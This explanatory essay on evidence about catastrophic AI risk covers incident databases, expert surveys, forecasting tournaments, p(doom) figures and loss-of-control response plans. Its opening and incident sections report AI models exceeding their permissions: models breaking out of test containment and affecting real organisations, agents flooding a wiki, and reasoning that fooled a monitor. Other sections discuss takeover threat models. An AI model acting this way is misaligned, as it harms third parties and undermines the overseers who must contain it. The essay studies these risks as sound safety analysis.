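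Some repairs also fail. OpenAI's August rules didn't stop the September model in time. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because that reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. After rebuilding its containment, OpenAI had its strongest models attack it. The models found new routes to the internet and ways out of specially protected machines, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Their ability to do this is alarming, but OpenAI was deliberately looking for holes, which is how repairs ought to work.

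The precursor argument is therefore a fairly strong reason to expect larger accidents like those of 2026, in which capable agents do expensive damage while pursuing an ordinary task. It is a much weaker reason to expect extinction, which would require further failures that did not occur in any of these incidents.

### What incident databases count

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that labels each event as an incident or a hazard. AI writes at least part of the entries. One entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers break-ins at three organisations. The AI Incident Database, a separate public list, records the Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 cases separately, as numbers 1627 and 1628. The number of "incidents" therefore depends on how an editor or a program separates one event from the next.

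The AI Incident Database has collected 16 reports about the Opus 4.7 break-in and one about several chatbots allegedly endorsing suicide to someone discussing their mental health. These counts reflect press coverage more than severity.

A list of failures can't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the times a system could have failed but didn't. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. When Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own runs in July, it found three cases involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The set-up probably explains most of the difference, since few of those 141,000 runs are likely to have had internet access.

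Some incidents never reach a database because the company involved does not disclose them. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company had known for weeks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

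Companies can also miss incidents in their own records. In a July search, Anthropic missed a January break-in, which it found in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A gradual loss of human influence would be even harder to record, because it might never involve a specific event that could be dated.

A growing list of incidents could mean that AI is failing more often, that people are using it more, or that companies are admitting more failures.

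### Why the absence of a catastrophe proves little

AI hasn't yet caused a global catastrophe, but the few years since ChatGPT appeared are too short a record to rule out any but very high yearly risks of one. They provide almost no evidence about the risk of takeover. As late as February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. If they were right, AI could not have taken over before then, so the fact that it didn't is little evidence of what more capable systems would do.

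Extinction has the further problem that nobody observes their own. Suppose one theory puts the yearly risk at 1% and another puts it at 20%. The chances of surviving four years are

0.99⁴ ≈ 96% and 0.80⁴ ≈ 41%

Survival would normally favour the first theory by a factor of about 2.3. But anyone asking the question has survived, whichever theory is true, so some philosophers think survival shouldn't count as evidence for either.

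Others disagree. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of many expert marksmen. The prisoner couldn't have observed being dead, but should still suspect that they all meant to miss. By the same reasoning, survival should count as evidence for the lower risk.

The dispute makes little practical difference here. A factor of 2.3 is weak evidence, and it applies only if the danger existed in all four years. If no AI system was yet able to cause extinction, survival was equally likely under both theories, and the factor is 1 on either view.

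A disaster that leaves survivors doesn't raise this problem, so the absence of an AI-made pandemic is evidence, but only about the systems that criminals have had so far. None of this is a reason to think that the risk of extinction is high, since the absence of an extinction in the record isn't evidence either way.

### Grading incidents and preparing for worse ones

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a July 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, found that governments and developers had no common framework for loss-of-control risks and that no one had set a clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The report recommends a shared definition of loss of control, response plans that developers regularly rehearse, and protection for whistleblowers, and it asks governments to consider mandatory reporting.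 It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

The Institute for Security and Technology proposes a scale from level 0, where there are no observed warning signs, to level 5, where people's means of control no longer work. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, and measurable harm is one of the signs of level 4. The Mythos 5 break-in would be hard to place because it happened during a test but harmed real organisations, and the scale seems designed for tests that stay inside the laboratory. The institute concedes that there is no hard evidence yet of AI's potential for loss of control. The break-ins of 2026 provide only part of that evidence, since they show models entering systems without permission but not resisting people's attempts to stop them.

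A more detailed plan comes from Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. It starts from the definition used by Bengio and colleagues and separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. For the costly ones, the response depends on whether an AI system is deliberately working against people:

| Severity | An AI system is undermining control | Control is slipping without such an opponent |
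|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Monitor closely, isolate the system, use other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sealed environments, human checkpoints |
| Class 1 | Shut down networks, cut off computing power, coordinate between countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks |
| Class 2 | Shut down power and factories, even at catastrophic cost | Shutdowns in several countries, separation of shared infrastructure |

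An opponent adapts, so people need a series of increasingly strong measures and must know in advance who can authorise them. An accidental spiral, such as automated systems competing for electricity faster than anyone can follow, should end once something breaks the connection between them. Gruetzemacher recommends stopping such spirals with automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. In either case, people must remove the threat before they turn everything back on, or it may start again.

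The most drastic measures could themselves kill a great many people. As an illustration, suppose that cutting off electricity across several countries would cost 10 million lives, and that otherwise an AI system would kill all 8 billion people with probability *p*. The shutdown would save lives on average if

p > 10 million / 8 billion = 1 in 800

If stores of food and medicine reduced the deaths from cutting the power to one million, the threshold would fall to 1 in 8,000. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that preparation makes leaders more willing to act. But such low thresholds also make a false alarm extremely dangerous, and the plan leaves detecting and verifying incidents to others. A government might have only hours to decide whether to cut the power, while Anthropic needed about seven months to find one break-in and several weeks to see that its first explanation of another was too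 favorable to the model.

If regaining control is impossible, no response plan can help, so Gruetzemacher would invest beforehand in safeguards that even a superintelligence couldn't get past by persuasion or hacking, such as power stations that people can shut down by hand and robots with authorisation requirements built into their hardware. If these work, they turn a permanent loss of control into a very damaging one that humanity could survive and recover from. Nobody has tried them on that scale, and in September 2026 an automatic shutdown, one of the mildest measures in the plan, failed at a leading AI company.

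## Expert surveys and forecasts

Researchers can't use a list of incidents to calculate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, so they ask people to estimate it. The estimates differ greatly from person to person and also depend on which outcome the question names.

### Three versions of a question about extinction

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey had three versions of a question about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each participant saw at most one (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

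| Cause named in the question | Period | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | No limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | No limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The first two medians are inconsistent. Failing to control AI is only one way that advances in AI could lead to extinction, since people might also use obedient AI to cause it. Extinction from loss of control therefore can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, yet the median was twice as high when the question specified loss of control. Different people answered the two versions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But the smaller 2022 survey produced the same two medians, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a specific cause probably makes the outcome easier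 to imagine.

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%, and a journalist can honestly report either.

Each of these figures combines the chance of human extinction with the chance that people survive but lose power. Someone who answered 5% might have meant a 4% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of losing power, or the reverse. AI Impacts also asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be if AI came to outperform people at every task. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, with a mean of 9%, although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

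AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The latest published answers to these questions from a large group of AI researchers are therefore three years old and predate the systems that caused alarm in 2026.

### Who answers, and what they see first

Who is surveyed can affect the results more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to the audience at an event at Harvard. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. People who attend an event about AI risk are probably already worried about it.

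Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, so that sample was also self-selected, though less strongly. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part. He thought many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

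Showing respondents a few examples first can drastically change their estimates. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates who first saw the odds of other rare events gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower than those who didn't. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway, but nobody has tested them this way.

By contrast, Karanam concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that researchers mostly aren't concerned, based on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 of them. This may not conflict with the 5% median, since a researcher can give a probability of 5% and still worry mainly about other things. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern.

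Two surveys from autumn 2026 measured attitudes instead of probabilities. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. About 35% of respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey preferred slower progress, but the questions differ too much to measure a change. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) found that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. That majority could include both an expert who estimates the risk at 0.2% and would tolerate 0.1%, and one who estimates it at 50%.

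### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had specialists and superforecasters debate their estimates for months. Superforecasters are people whose past forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions, were unusually accurate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that they stay accurate over several years.

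The tournament defined AI catastrophe and AI extinction separately. Catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that AI reduced the population to below 5,000. The extinction definition is slightly broader than the death of every human, and RAND's researchers thought a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

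| Outcome by 2100 | Median AI specialist | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

The specialists thought extinction was a quarter as likely as catastrophe, and the superforecasters thought it was less than a fifth as likely. Quoting a specialist's figure for catastrophe as a figure for extinction therefore quadruples the specialist's estimate of extinction. The two groups disagreed so much that the specialists gave extinction a higher probability than the superforecasters gave catastrophe.

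Members of each group also disagreed widely with one another. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) notes that in nearly every group, estimates of the chance of extinction ranged from 0% to about 75%. The highest median, 4.75%, came from experts on existential risk in general, who were not AI specialists.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and could win money for persuasive arguments. Few changed their minds. Superforecasters tended to start from how rarely anything has killed a large share of humanity, whereas specialists gave more weight to arguments about what a new kind of technology could do. Neither side could prove the other wrong, because no event expected within a few months would show who was right about what would happen by 2100.

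The institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. After weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Much of the remaining disagreement was about how quickly the world usually changes and which side should bear the burden of proof.

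Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain some disagreement among AI experts more widely. In a 2025 survey of 111 of them, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a central step in the takeover argument. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to look them up. The tournament results suggest that explaining the arguments to sceptics wouldn't persuade most of them.

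### What forecasters expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has repeatedly surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the panel's ninth round, from May and June 2026.

The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. The superforecasters' higher estimate than the experts' suggests that the low extinction risk they estimated in 2022 didn't come from a general belief that AI is harmless. Panel members most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

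The other disaster was a catastrophe like the one in the tournament, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. For this disaster, the experts gave separate answers for a scenario of slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
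|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even with rapid progress, the median expert thought AI was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe that killed 800 million people by 2050. The probability given was less than a tenth of the 62% for the smaller event, in which AI kills 50 people.

An overall estimate would also require the chance of each scenario. If the two were equally likely and nothing else could happen, the figure for 2100 would be

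0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%

In an earlier LEAP survey, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would say, in 2030, that events most resembled the rapid scenario. This is not the probability of rapid progress, because someone who was sure that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute first reported the figure as the probability of rapid progress by 2030, but corrected the wording after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out the mistake.

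### Five well-known estimates of p(doom)

The most widely repeated estimates come from individuals, and lists of them often omit what each person meant. The table combines figures from Axios and from Grey and Segerie with the wording of Amodei's estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | By when |
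|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Within 30 years, as of late 2024 |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | Not given |
| Elon Musk | About 20%, or 10–30% | Not defined | Not given |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | Not defined | Not given |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9%, or 99.99% | Not defined | Not given |

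Only Hinton's estimate specifies both an outcome and a date, but it also varies, since *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists Hinton at 50%. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". The two figures for Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, differ only slightly, but humanity's chance of escape is ten times as high under one as under the other. It is doubtful that anyone can judge probabilities that finely.

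Grey and Segerie list Paul Christiano's p(doom) as 46%. That figure comes from a 2023 post in which Christiano estimated the chances of several outcomes. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, a 22% chance of an AI takeover, and a 20% chance that most people would die within those ten years. Any of the three could have been listed as his p(doom).

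People can misreport a forecast's date as easily as its outcome. Shendruk, while criticising Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction "within the next decade", gave the deadline as 2030, which is earlier than Hubinger's.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion, but forecasters of human extinction from AI have neither similar past cases nor a tested theory. They rely instead on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Shendruk quotes, deny that forecasters have any "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's.

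They also argued that nobody can check whether a person is good at estimating small probabilities of disaster. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of many unrelated disasters. If the forecaster is right, the chance that none of 300 happens is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

About 300 forecasts of a 1% risk would have to pass without a single disaster before anyone could say with much confidence that 1% was too high. Nobody has a record like that for threats to all of humanity.

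Grace and colleagues concede that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting, but point out that averages of many unreliable guesses have been fairly accurate in other fields. Shendruk objects that an average of baseless numbers is also baseless. Averaging helps only if people's errors are at least partly independent, so that they cancel out, but AI experts read the same books and argue with the same colleagues, so they may make the same errors.

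For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the first AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human researchers. The models' agreement adds almost no evidence about the risk, because they learned from overlapping collections of human writing, probably including the surveys themselves. Of their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

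A better reply is that governments have to act under uncertainty anyway, and even a rough estimate can sometimes settle what to do. Imagine a delay in AI development that would halve the risk of extinction but cost 100,000 lives because new medicines arrived later. It would save lives on average if the risk *p* satisfied

0.5 × p × 8 billion > 100,000

which means any *p* above 1 in 40,000. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 150 times higher than that, so they and the specialists should both favour the delay. If it cost 100 million lives, the threshold would be 2.5%, and the specialists' 3% would support the delay while the superforecasters' figure would not.

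Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong objection to this kind of calculation. Because extinction is so bad, even a tiny invented probability can seem to justify an enormous sacrifice, and the assumption that the delay halves the risk is as much a guess as the risk itself. They would rather have governments choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. That is sound advice where such policies exist, but a government deciding whether to permit a training run can't always find one, and its decision won't be neutral just because it refuses to name a probability. The published estimates show that many informed people take the danger seriously, but they can't support a policy that makes sense if the risk is 3% and doesn't if it is 0.4%.

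### Forecasting progress and forecasting disaster

Forecasts of AI progress are much easier to check. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts covering 18 months and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

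Participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it about 9%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

Some superforecasters have since adjusted their forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028. The median expert expected this by 2030, and the public by 2037.

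Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, many of them junior AI professionals, whose median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of the group put the chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes above 10%. Their accuracy is a much stronger reason to take their dates for AI progress seriously than to adopt their estimates of disaster.

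An AI takeover or human extinction is harder to forecast than an AI system's test scores, which people can often predict by extending a trend and check within months. No past takeovers exist to extrapolate from, and no one gets regular feedback on estimates of extinction. Whether a disaster happens also depends on how people respond to the danger. LEAP's forecasters disagreed about whether smaller accidents would lead governments to act before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity, and skill at predicting mathematics scores is little help in predicting how governments will respond.

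Capability is also only one part of the estimate:

P(disaster) = P(AI is capable enough) × P(disaster, if it is)

A forecaster who gave dangerous capabilities a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and now considers them certain should double their estimate of disaster, if nothing else changes. An estimate of 0.38% would become 0.76%, still well below the specialists' 3%. Faster progress could also raise the chance that these capabilities lead to disaster, because people would have less time to prepare. LEAP's experts seem to have allowed for this, since their estimate for 2100 was five times higher if progress was rapid than if it was slow. Superforecasters who relied on slow progress in 2022 therefore have good reason to raise their estimates, although they can't work out the size of the increase from that error alone.

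Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive can change without a change in forecasts of its risk. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates that respondents to AI Impacts' surveys expected for human-level AI moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the question's wording, but their median estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment stayed the same.

### The forecasts of November 2026

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. A company has reached this milestone when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that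 AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Less than three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had written that their forecasts had hardly changed. The main new evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. That works out to a speed-up from AI alone of

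2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3, which would put AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.4, so the forecast depends heavily on a rough estimate for one company. In October, Google had found no significant acceleration of its own research from start to finish.

These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, not of whether anyone will die or lose power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, distinguishes the time until AI has some capability from the times until people can no longer change the outcome, AI is visibly in charge, and everyone is dead. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and considers it possible but unlikely that people will lose the ability to change the outcome that year.

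The same week, Christiano warned an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano meant that AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and making the decisions that matter on Earth, and that even a president could not stop them. He thought it "reasonably likely many people would die" during or soon after the takeover. In a subheading, Wells turned this into a prediction that AI will probably kill most of us.

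Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, since Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, describes the system as powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano also estimates about a 50% chance of an AI takeover in the next three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. The three-year period comes from EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

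| Forecast | Exact outcome | Period | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | 2027 | Likely, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Christiano | AI is able to overthrow the government | One year | About 33%, without a slowdown |
| Christiano | AI takes over | Three years | "High risk" |
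| Median LEAP expert | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 10%, with rapid progress |

By the start of 2028 it should be fairly clear whether the first two forecasts were right. Christiano's warning of a takeover will be harder to score, because the risk may have been high even if no takeover has happened by November 2029.
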